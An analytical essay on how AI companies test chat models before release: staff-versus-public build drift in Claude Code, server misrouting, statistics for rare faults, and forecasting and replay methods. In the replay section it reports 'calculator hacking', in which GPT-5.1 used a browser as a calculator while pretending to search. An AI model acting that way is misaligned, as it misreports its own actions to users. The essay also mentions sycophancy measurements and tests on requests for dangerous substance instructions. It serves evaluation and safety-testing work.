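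A panel of recruited testers can include people a workforce lacks, such as retirees or native Portuguese speakers. It is probably the best way to check how the model handles different languages and age groups, where who the tester is matters more than whether they urgently need help. A panel is less suited to testing conversations with people in distress, because a company can't ethically recruit people in a crisis to find out how an untested model responds to them. For those conversations, it has to rely on clinicians, role-play and careful monitoring after release.

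Outside pilots and alpha groups come closest to real use. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to its competitors, though he thought Microsoft's release had been irresponsible. A small pilot is one compromise, if someone reads the complaints and can delay the launch. It also has to last long enough. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task on ChatGPT as in their first four weeks. A two-week pilot would miss many of the uses that newcomers eventually find.

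People who volunteer for an alpha phase like the one OpenAI planned are likely to write useful reports, but they are also likely to be enthusiasts. About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of employed Americans. This overrepresentation is roughly in line with those occupations' share of Claude use, so a similar group of volunteers might represent existing customers fairly well, but it would represent future customers less well. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), early adopters favored uses such as coding, while later users made a much wider range of requests, including questions about sports and home maintenance.

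Simulated users avoid most of these recruitment problems, and Anthropic has made them less artificial by using real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button and in which older models had been sycophantic. It gave part of each conversation to a new model as though that model had written the earlier replies, then graded what it wrote next. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. Claude Opus 4.7 showed about half as much sycophancy about relationships as Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not attribute the drop to any one part of the training because so much else had changed between the two models. The method works well for checking whether a known fault has returned, but it can't reveal a fault that no user has shared and no grader is looking for.

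A sensible plan would start by sorting staff and public conversations with the same classifier and listing the tasks that are common among the public but rare among staff. The company can fill most of those gaps within days by assigning the tasks to staff. It can then save its outside testers, who are slower and more expensive, for conversations where it matters that the person really wants the answer.

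## Giving staff the same product the public gets

An employee can give the right model a typical task and still miss a fault, because the fault may be in a part of the build that the employee doesn't have. Something like this happened at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. Users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse at programming, but the company's staff could not at first reproduce the problems.

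Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The model had not become worse, and the changes did not affect customers who connected to it directly from their own programs.

### How staff and public builds drift apart

Companies that give new features to employees first, as the Claude Code team does, often use feature flags, switches in the code that turn a feature on for some people and off for others. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the code contained dozens of flags for features that looked finished but hadn't shipped.

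Monzón's *Claude Code's Dual Build* describes code that Anthropic removes from the public version rather than switching it off. This code includes several tools and a label that employees' copies attach to every request they send to the company's servers. Monzón speculates that the label unlocks experimental models or higher limits. Monzón also reports that the staff version's instructions asked the model to be rigorous and check unusual cases, while the public version had no equivalent.

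Flags also pile up, because engineers add them faster than they remove them. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, counted 155 active flags in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 403 in GitLab, a platform for software developers. The median Kubernetes flag lasted 734 days before someone deleted it. Each on-off flag doubles the number of combinations, so ten flags allow 1,024 and 155 allow more than 10^46. Most flags don't affect each other and most combinations never occur, but there are still too many for any company to test them all. Employees who all share the same settings will test only one combination.

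### The lower default effort

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, called the new level a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users.

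Internal tests had already shown that at medium effort the model did slightly worse and answered much faster on most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about the loss in quality but misjudged how much users would mind it. An average over many tasks can hide how much they mind, because it combines faster answers to easy requests with worse answers to hard ones, which may lose someone an afternoon.

Anthropic didn't report which effort level its employees used. People who know a product well tend to choose their own settings, so staff may have rarely used the new default even if they had the public version installed.

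Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, not necessarily because they were satisfied with it. One person who replied to Cherny hadn't known about the change until the quality of the work collapsed, and spent about a day fixing it. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7.

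### The bug that discarded earlier reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, to avoid processing everything again at each message. When a session has been idle for a while, the servers delete the cache, and the next message is slow and expensive.

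On March 26, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session that had been idle for more than an hour by removing the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept removing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. As the model lost the record of why it had acted, it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The constant deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their usage allowances unexpectedly fast.

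The bug passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and staff use. Anthropic named two unrelated changes that made it hard to reproduce. One was an employee-only experiment with how its servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, and it happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tested the public version.

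Anthropic didn't explain how a display change could do this. One candidate is a February change that Cherny described, which hid the reasoning from the screen and from transcripts stored on the user's computer. Users could switch summaries of the reasoning back on. If that change was responsible, users who had switched the summaries on would have had the bug, but an engineer using the public version with its default settings would usually have seen nothing wrong.

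Anthropic also called idle sessions a "corner case", which many users disputed. Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described planning a task with Claude, starting it, and then getting coffee or switching to another project, often for more than an hour. These are heavy users who chose to comment, so their accounts don't show how common the habit is. But leaving a programming session open over lunch is not unusual, and a tester could do it on purpose.

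Specific reports from users eventually led engineers to the bug. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the related code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Better automated review may therefore catch some such bugs before employees have to.

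### The instruction to write less

Staff did have the third change before the public got it. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, saw no decline on the tests it chose, and released it with the new model on April 16.

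*Steering Behavior Through Prompts*, a chapter of an online guide to Claude Code's source code, quotes the same limits from an earlier version in which only employees received them. A programmer gave the reason in a comment beside them: "Ant-only to measure quality impact first." ("Ant" is the company's nickname for its staff.) According to the comment, the limits reduced the model's output by about 1.2% compared with asking it to be concise.

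This was textbook dogfooding, and it still failed. Anthropic investigated the complaints by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. Nobody should expect an employee to notice a drop that small. A model that had been completing 80 tasks in 100 would now complete 77 or 78, and a programmer doesn't do the same day's work twice to compare the results.

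The staff build may also have weakened the instruction's effect. Anthropic found that the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. If the employees' prompt also had the line about rigor that Monzón found, that line might have offset some of the word limit's effect. This is only a guess, but it shows why testing a new line inside a different prompt isn't the same as testing what customers will get.

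InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* listed differences between staff and public builds among the reasons Anthropic missed all three faults. That explanation best fits the fault that discarded reasoning. Anthropic saw the effect of lowering the effort level and accepted it. To catch the problem with the word limit, it needed a better test more than it needed staff to use the public build.

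### What outsiders saw

The three changes affected different users at different times, so when Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the accusation that it hadn't been open. Still, staff who use a product all day without trouble will naturally suspect the customer's setup before their own, and if they use a different build, their good experience is poor evidence that the customer's works.

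The most thorough outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. VentureBeat dates her complaint to April 2, before Anthropic had corrected anything. She analyzed 6,852 stored sessions and found that Claude Code had shifted from reading code first toward editing it first. Cherny, apparently replying to this analysis, objected that the display change could hide reasoning from stored transcripts even when the model had done it. He was probably right about part of the data, but counts of the model's actions, such as how often it read a file before changing it, don't depend on seeing its reasoning.

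### Faults in the servers

The faults of August and September 2025 lay in the servers that ran Anthropic's models, so even an identical copy of the program would not have protected staff from them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that on August 5, some requests to its Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer conversations, and those servers gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers made the problem far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to the model. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

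The share of users is larger than the share of requests because each person sends many requests. If every request has the same independent chance p of going astray, the chance that someone who sends n requests is affected at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.8% of requests are affected, a user who makes 50 requests has about a 33% chance of hitting at least one affected request. At a rate of 16%, the chance is already 29% after two requests. Anthropic's 30% figure covers the whole episode and counts only Claude Code users, so it can't be derived from either rate alone, but the same principle applies, and users who make more requests are more likely to be affected.

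Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to a server, the same person's follow-up requests were likely to go there too, which concentrated the harm on fewer people. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 requests each and 0.8% of the total, or 400 requests, go to the wrong servers. If each request is routed independently, about 330 people are affected, most of them only once or twice. If the routing is perfectly sticky, eight people get all 400 bad answers and no good ones. The real pattern lay somewhere between these extremes.

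Those eight people would be certain that the model had deteriorated, and the other 992 would not understand the complaint. An employee who checked a complaint by entering the same question would probably reach a healthy server and get a good answer. The misrouting rate also depended on where customers bought access. On Amazon's cloud service, it never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Two more faults began in late August. One was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips, which occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The other affected how the system picks the next word from the most probable candidates. A shortcut for finding those candidates sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same question could work once and fail the next time,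 and turning on debugging tools could make the fault disappear.

Anthropic's benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules then slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges that had gone wrong. Users can get around this by sharing their conversations. In a later case, a user supplied the reference numbers of five conversations, and Cherny read them and found that the model had invented facts in exactly the turns where it had done no reasoning. Employees can share bad conversations too, which is a good reason to send staff requests through the same servers as everyone else's.

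After these faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that served its customers. In the April 2026 Hacker News thread, a commenter asked why those tests hadn't caught the new problems. Anthropic didn't explain this in its account. The tests may have used fresh sessions, which couldn't trigger a bug that requires a session to be idle for an hour.

### A procedure for checking parity

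OpenAI provides the best published example of a company moving its staff onto the public setup. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex had become worse, though OpenAI's own use had shown no immediate sign of it. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the company moved all internal use to the public setup and assigned a team to investigate full-time. The team found several smaller causes but no single large one.

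A company can check that staff get the same product as the public by recording the configurations of staff sessions and a random sample of public sessions, then investigating every difference. This doesn't require anyone to read users' conversations.

1. The model. Engineers should compare the exact snapshot and any smaller models to which the product passes work. InfoQ reported complaints that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, which they could see only in detailed logs.

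2. The system prompt. The text to compare is what the model finally receives, after every flag has taken effect. OpenAI's team compared the raw input to its model across months of versions and found two extra line breaks, which turned out to be harmless. Claude Code now has different system prompts for different models, as its developers told Willison, so one comparison isn't enough.

3. Settings. Some staff should use the public defaults and leave them alone. Others should try the alternatives that customers most often choose, since a default can hide a bug as easily as a staff setting can.

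4. Experiments. Engineers should list every flag and server trial that applies to employees' accounts and switch off those that the public doesn't have. OpenAI removed more than 60 flags during its investigation and was removing 80 more.

5. Hardware. Staff requests should reach every type of server that public requests reach, and each feedback report should record which machine produced the answer. OpenAI tested each type separately, found slight problems on some older machines and stopped using them.

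6. Session length. Testers need long sessions, and also sessions that they abandon for an hour or a night and then resume. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, and OpenAI's tests showed that quality fell as the number of these summaries increased.

7. Account limits. Some employees should have an ordinary subscriber's allowance. In a Hacker News thread started by 6keZbCECT2uB, Cherny explained that returning to a very long session after an idle hour could use up a significant part of a user's limit with one message. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* points out that employees of AI companies don't feel such costs. Someone with unlimited use won't notice an allowance disappearing too quickly.

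Using the public build gives employees a chance to encounter a fault, but someone still has to recognize it and trace it. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user's account with nearly the same title as OpenAI's, describes a problem with how Codex ran other programs. The cause was a security measure that took effect in release versions, starting with one shipped on October 1, 2025. OpenAI published its findings on October 31 without identifying the problem. The user reported the cause on January 8, 2026, along with a way to reproduce the problem, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

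### What parity costs

Employees who use the public build no longer test unreleased features. This is a loss because some features need long internal use before they are fit to release. For example, Claude Code's auto mode has a second model judge whether an action is safe so that the user needn't approve each one. Anthropic's staff used it from January 2026, and the public got it on March 24. With half as many employees trying it, the company would have needed roughly twice as long to gather the same experience, or would have released it with less.

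Anthropic promised only that "a larger share" of its staff would use the exact public build. OpenAI moved everyone, but only until it considered its investigation resolved. Splitting staff between the public and internal builds seems better as a permanent arrangement, provided the company decides who uses which. If employees choose, the most enthusiastic users will keep the new features, and the public build will go to those who use the product least. Assigning staff at random and rotating them every month or so would avoid this. The company would also have to check which version people actually open, since anyone who misses a staff-only tool will be tempted to switch back.

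When staff get a version matters as much as how many of them use it. Employees who receive each public version on the day of its release can help get a fault fixed sooner, but customers are exposed to it just as early. To catch it before then, staff need the version that the company is about to release, with its final system prompt and without internal experiments. For a model that isn't public yet, this is the only way to give staff the same product the public will get. Anthropic has promised a waiting time before release, which engineers call a soak period, for any change that might make Claude Code less capable. A few days could be enough to expose a bug that appears after an idle hour, if the testers' copies have the same display settings as those of the customers it would affect.

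## How much staff use is enough to find a rare fault

The length of a soak period and the number of employees needed depend on how rare a fault the company wants to find. If someone could recognize the fault in a single conversation, a short formula gives a rough estimate. Verbal tics need a different calculation because a single response can't show that a word has become too common.

### The chance of at least one report

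Let p be the fault's rate per conversation, and q the chance that an employee who meets the fault notices it and reports it. Each conversation then has a chance pq of producing a report. As with Anthropic's misrouted requests, if the conversations are independent, the chance that none of the n produces a report is (1 − pq)^n, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − pq)^n

Suppose 1,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day for 10 days, for a total of 200,000 conversations. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, employees will encounter it about 20 times. If they report one encounter in ten, the company can expect two reports and has about an 86% chance of receiving at least one.

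The table gives the chance of at least one report from the same 200,000 conversations for other faults and other reporting habits.

| Fault's rate | Staff report every case | Staff report 1 in 10 | Staff report 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |

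The formula depends only on the product of the three numbers, so a tenfold drop in reporting lowers the chance of a report as much as a tenfold drop in use. In the example, running the test for 20 days instead of 10 would raise the chance of at least one report from 86% to 98%. Getting staff to report one encounter in five would do the same and is probably easier. Aiming for more than one report may also be worthwhile, since a single one is easy to dismiss. The chance of at least two in the original 10 days is only 59%.

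### When nobody reports a fault

If the ten days pass without a report, the fault may be absent or just rare. Statisticians usually ask how common it could be and still have a 5% chance of not appearing. If staff would report every case, that rate is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

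Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 300 trouble-free operations can rule out a complication rate much above 1%, but not a lower rate.

With no reports from 200,000 conversations, the upper limit on the fault's rate is 3/200,000, or 0.0015%, if staff report every case they meet. If they report only a fraction q of cases, the lack of reports limits the rate of reported cases, pq, so the limit on the fault's rate, p, becomes 3/(nq) for n conversations. If they report one case in ten, the limit is 0.015%, or about one conversation in 6,700. Among 50 million public conversations a day, a fault at that rate would occur 7,500 times.

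*Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's people answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary is at least rare there. The same result is much weaker evidence of that if only 10% answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before accepting that they found none.

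A company rarely knows q, but can estimate it for a fault it has already identified. If a search of stored conversations finds 20 cases and staff reported two of them, q was about 0.1. Estimates made this way will usually be too high for faults in general, because engineers only think to search for faults that somebody reported.

Until it has such an estimate, the company should not use the number of reports to measure how often the fault occurs. In the example, the fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, but there are only two reports in 200,000 conversations, or one in 100,000. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies not to calculate a side effect's frequency from these reports.

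Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that a deliberately cautious upper limit can lead to poor decisions, and that analysts should combine the new data with what they already know. If a company's last five models all had a certain fault at about 0.001%, it would be odd to plan for 0.015% in the sixth just because the staff test was small. Past experience helps with familiar faults, but a company has little of it for a fault that nobody has seen before.

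The limit also applies to each fault separately. If a model had 20 faults at exactly the limit, each would have a 5% chance of producing no reports, so the company should expect one of them to go unreported.

### Verbal tics

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, but a rise of that size would, for example, take the word from 0.1% of answers to 0.275%.

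Someone who reads 400 answers would expect to see the word 0.4 times with the old version and 1.1 times with the new one. About 30% of people reading the new version would see it at least twice, but so would about 6% of those reading the old version. No one could reliably distinguish the two versions from their own experience. If 500 people pool their answers, the expected counts are 200 and 550. The old version's count would rarely differ from 200 by more than about 30 by chance, so the difference is unmistakable.

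A standard formula gives the number of answers that engineers need from each version to detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real change of this size. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two rates, and the bottom of the fraction contains the size of the change. For rates of 0.1% and 0.275%, the result is about 9,600 answers per version, and the word would appear about 10 times with the old version and 26 times with the new one.

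Smaller changes take far more data to detect. "Gremlin" rose by only 52% over the same period. If it also started at 0.1%, engineers would need about 73,000 answers per version to detect it. The two sets of answers should come from similar requests, because a change in what people ask about can change the vocabulary as much as a new model can.

### Many answers from one person

The figure of 9,600 assumes that the answers are independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Someone writing a fantasy novel will see goblins whichever version they use. If each person contributes m answers, statisticians divide the total by

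1 + (m − 1)ρ

to get the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. Here ρ (rho) measures how much more alike one person's answers are than answers to different people. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if they are identical in the respect that matters, such as whether they contain the word.

Even a small ρ greatly reduces the effective sample size when each person contributes many answers. If ρ is 0.01, 9,600 answers from 24 people contributing 400 each are equivalent to only about 1,900 independent answers. The same number from 960 people contributing ten each is equivalent to about 8,800.

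Goblin mentions were much more clustered than that. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality that accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others. If each user kept to one personality and the overall rate was 0.275%, ρ would be nearly 0.05, and the 9,600 answers from 24 people would be equivalent to fewer than 500 independent answers.

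A small group might also contain no Nerdy users. If 2.5% of people chose that personality, a random group of 24 would have none about 54% of the time. A group without any would see the word at a third of its true average rate, however many answers its members read.

Clustering weakens the formula for rare faults in the same way. Suppose a fault affects only people with a setting that one user in 1,000 has. There is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 randomly chosen employees has that setting, in which case they will never encounter the fault, even if they test for a year. A company that can either add testers or extend the test should therefore usually add testers.

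### Why searching many words produces false alarms

If engineers compare the frequencies of 10,000 words in the two versions and test each at the 5% level, they should expect about 500 to look significantly different even if the model hasn't changed. A real tic would be hard to pick out among them.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of words tested, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. For 10,000 words, this replaces the 1.96 in the formula with about 4.56 and raises the number of answers needed per version from 9,600 to about 36,000. Engineers could instead use one set of answers to pick out suspicious words, then test only those words on a fresh set.

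Staff can make the search much easier by suggesting a word to test. When OpenAI began checking GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained, a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Testing only two words needs hardly any correction for multiple comparisons. But the test should use new answers, because the answers that raised the suspicion are likely to contain the word unusually often by chance.

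Very large samples have the opposite problem. With 200,000 answers per version, a rise from 0.1% to 0.13% would usually be statistically significant, although no reader would notice it.

### How many people find how many problems

Researchers who test the design of ordinary software have long argued about how many testers they need. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analyzed 11 studies of products such as a word processor and a telephone banking system. In five of them, experimenters watched people use the product, and in the other six, evaluators inspected it for faults. The number of different problems that i people had found closely followed this formula:

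Found(i) = N × (1 − (1 − λ)^i)

N is the total number of problems and λ (lambda) is the chance that one person finds the average problem. The formula is the same as the detection formula, with people in place of conversations. Nielsen and Landauer also recognized that a problem is found only if a user runs into it and the experimenter realizes that the user has.

λ, the share of problems that one person finds, ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 and averaged 0.31. At the average, five people would find 84% of the problems, and many designers came to assume that five testers were enough. At 0.12, five people would find only 47%.

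*Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested the five-user rule by drawing random groups from 60 users. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. Every group of ten found at least 80%, and every group of 20 at least 95%. A company that runs one test with five people can't tell whether they found nearly all of the problems or only about half.

A more basic criticism is that a single average hides how much problems differ. Suppose one person has a 60% chance of finding each problem in half of a product's problems, and a 2% chance of finding each problem in the other half. The average is still 31%, but five people would find only 54% of the problems. Fifteen people would find only 63%, while the formula predicts more than 99%. The obvious problems turn up quickly and then keep turning up, which makes the testing look more complete than it is.

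Faults in a chat model can be far harder to find than that. Five people may be enough to discover that a model writes badly, but not to find a rare fault. In the earlier example, one employee who has 200 conversations has a 0.2% chance of reporting the one-in-10,000 fault, so five employees would have about a 1% chance between them.

Nielsen and Landauer's data suggest a way to judge when to stop. Fifteen people found 145 problems in a suite of office programs, and 76 of those were each found by only one person. When more than half of the problems have turned up only once, many more probably remain undiscovered. A company could count complaints the same way during a staff test. If most new complaints repeat old ones, more testing by the same people may add little. If most problems have been reported by only one person, it is too early to stop, although poor reporting can produce the same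 pattern.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast failures that never occur during testing. Because a model's answers vary, a request that usually gets a safe answer may get a dangerous one once in 10,000 tries. The paper's term for this chance is the request's elicitation probability, and engineers can measure it even when every answer they have seen is safe.

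The method measures this probability for each request in a small sample, fits a straight line to the ten riskiest, and extends the line to larger numbers of requests. Each request gets a score s = −log(−log(elicitation probability)), and the line is:

log(share of requests scoring above s) = a × s + b

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 produces the bad answer once in a million tries (10^−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, to 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest request in 100,000 would produce the bad answer about 1.7% of the time.

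In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the greatest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For efficiency, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is not quite the same as the probability of a harmful answer.

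The method assumes that the test requests are typical of those the model will receive after release, but staff requests are not. If some rare kind of request is far riskier than the rest and the sample doesn't contain it, the line describes only the safer requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports this problem in a test that used real prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

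One approach is to retrain the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecasts' squared error by factors of 14 to 60. This is a clever idea for known risks, but it requires a score for the behavior, so it can't help with an oddity that nobody has identified.

Other researchers deliberately make failures more common, then estimate how often they would normally occur. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies models that had received extra training to make a particular failure rarer. The method compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word before and after this training. It then shifts those probabilities in the opposite direction until the failure is common enough to count, and extrapolates to the failure rate without the shift.

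One test model had learned to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. It typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, so measuring its error rate directly took a few hundred thousand. ALE estimated the rate from about 1,000 graded attempts. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, including some for failures as rare as one in 100,000.

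*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a related method that uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct measurement. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and concentrate sampling on partly written answers that seem to be heading toward a failure.

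Making a rare failure more common so that it can be measured may also change the form it takes. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates how often a model fails by mixing it with a less safe one, and a reader objected that the second model may fail differently. If the less safe model's usual insult is "numbskull", mixing in more of that model will make the word more common but won't affect "buffoon", so the estimate could miss most of the original model's insults. When failures took several forms, Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar weakness in one of their two ways of calculating the rate.

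These methods are most useful after an employee has reported something. If an employee gets an alarming reply that nobody can reproduce, engineers can use the same request to estimate whether the reply occurs once in 100 tries or once in 100,000.

### Replaying the public's conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe an OpenAI method that does not rely on staff requests. They took ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and had the new model write the next reply. They then used automated graders to check the replies for misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across several GPT-5 models, excluding any by employees.

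For GPT-5.4, researchers calculated in advance how rare a new kind of misbehavior they could expect to detect. They assumed that their audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, so to keep the total chance of missing any at 5%, they could accept only a 0.5% chance of missing each one. A behavior has to appear about 20 times on average before the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times falls that low. In roughly 700,000 replies, that is a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000.

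That is about five times rarer than the 0.015% limit for the staff test, although one figure counts replies and the other counts conversations. It is also hard to check the assumption that the audit would find anything that appeared ten times. Williams and colleagues' main evidence is that the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. This was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the period they studied, and it was fairly common.

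The replayed conversations also helped predict how often known misbehavior would occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attributed most of this error to differences between the replay system and the real product. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior they tracked in GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they did better where the rates had changed a lot.

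Replaying conversations could work well for verbal tics too. Engineers could take one conversation from each of 36,000 users and have both the old and the new model write the next reply. That would be enough to check 10,000 words for a rise as large as the one in the goblin example. Because each user would contribute only one conversation, no heavy user could distort the result.

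## How staff get used to quirks and stop reporting them

An employee who meets a one-in-10,000 fault has probably never seen it before, so it may stand out. A quirk that turns up every day is easier to notice at first but also easier to get used to. Employees may stop noticing it, see that it is no worse than last month, joke about it, or work around it. Some will be too proud of the product to complain, and others won't want to delay a launch over something small. Nobody appears to have measured how often any of this happens at AI companies, so most of the evidence comes from other settings.

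### Habituation

Habituation means that a person responds less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. Suppose 1,000 employees each see the model use the word "wedge" three times a working day and at first report one sighting in 500. The company receives 30 reports in the first week. If the share they report halves every week, it receives about four in the fourth week, although the model uses the word as often as before. A manager who looks only at the reports might conclude that someone had nearly fixed the problem, so engineers should also count the word in stored conversations.

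Employees may also start using words the model overuses. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After 12 rounds and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 said afterward that they had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. A real verbal tic, such as calling a software bug a "goblin", would probably attract more attention than an ordinary word like "mug".

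The same researchers studied unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by tracking a blend of words that ChatGPT doesn't favor, chosen so that their combined use had previously risen and fallen with that of "delve". In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

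*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a smaller effect in 22.1 million words from similar podcasts. Twenty words that chatbots overuse became about 23% more common on average, while the frequency of their synonyms hardly changed. Six of the 20 became less common, and "delve" was too rare for its 47% rise to be statistically significant. The paper left open whether chatbots caused the change. Employees of AI companies presumably read far more chatbot text than most podcast guests do, so they may pick up its words faster. But neither team tested whether people who adopt a word stop finding it strange.

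There is also some evidence that familiarity alone doesn't stop staff from reporting a quirk. OpenAI employees had seen goblins in earlier models, yet they reported them more as time went on and noticed the habit immediately when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. However, the habit had been growing from one model to the next, and people may find it harder to get used to something that keeps increasing.

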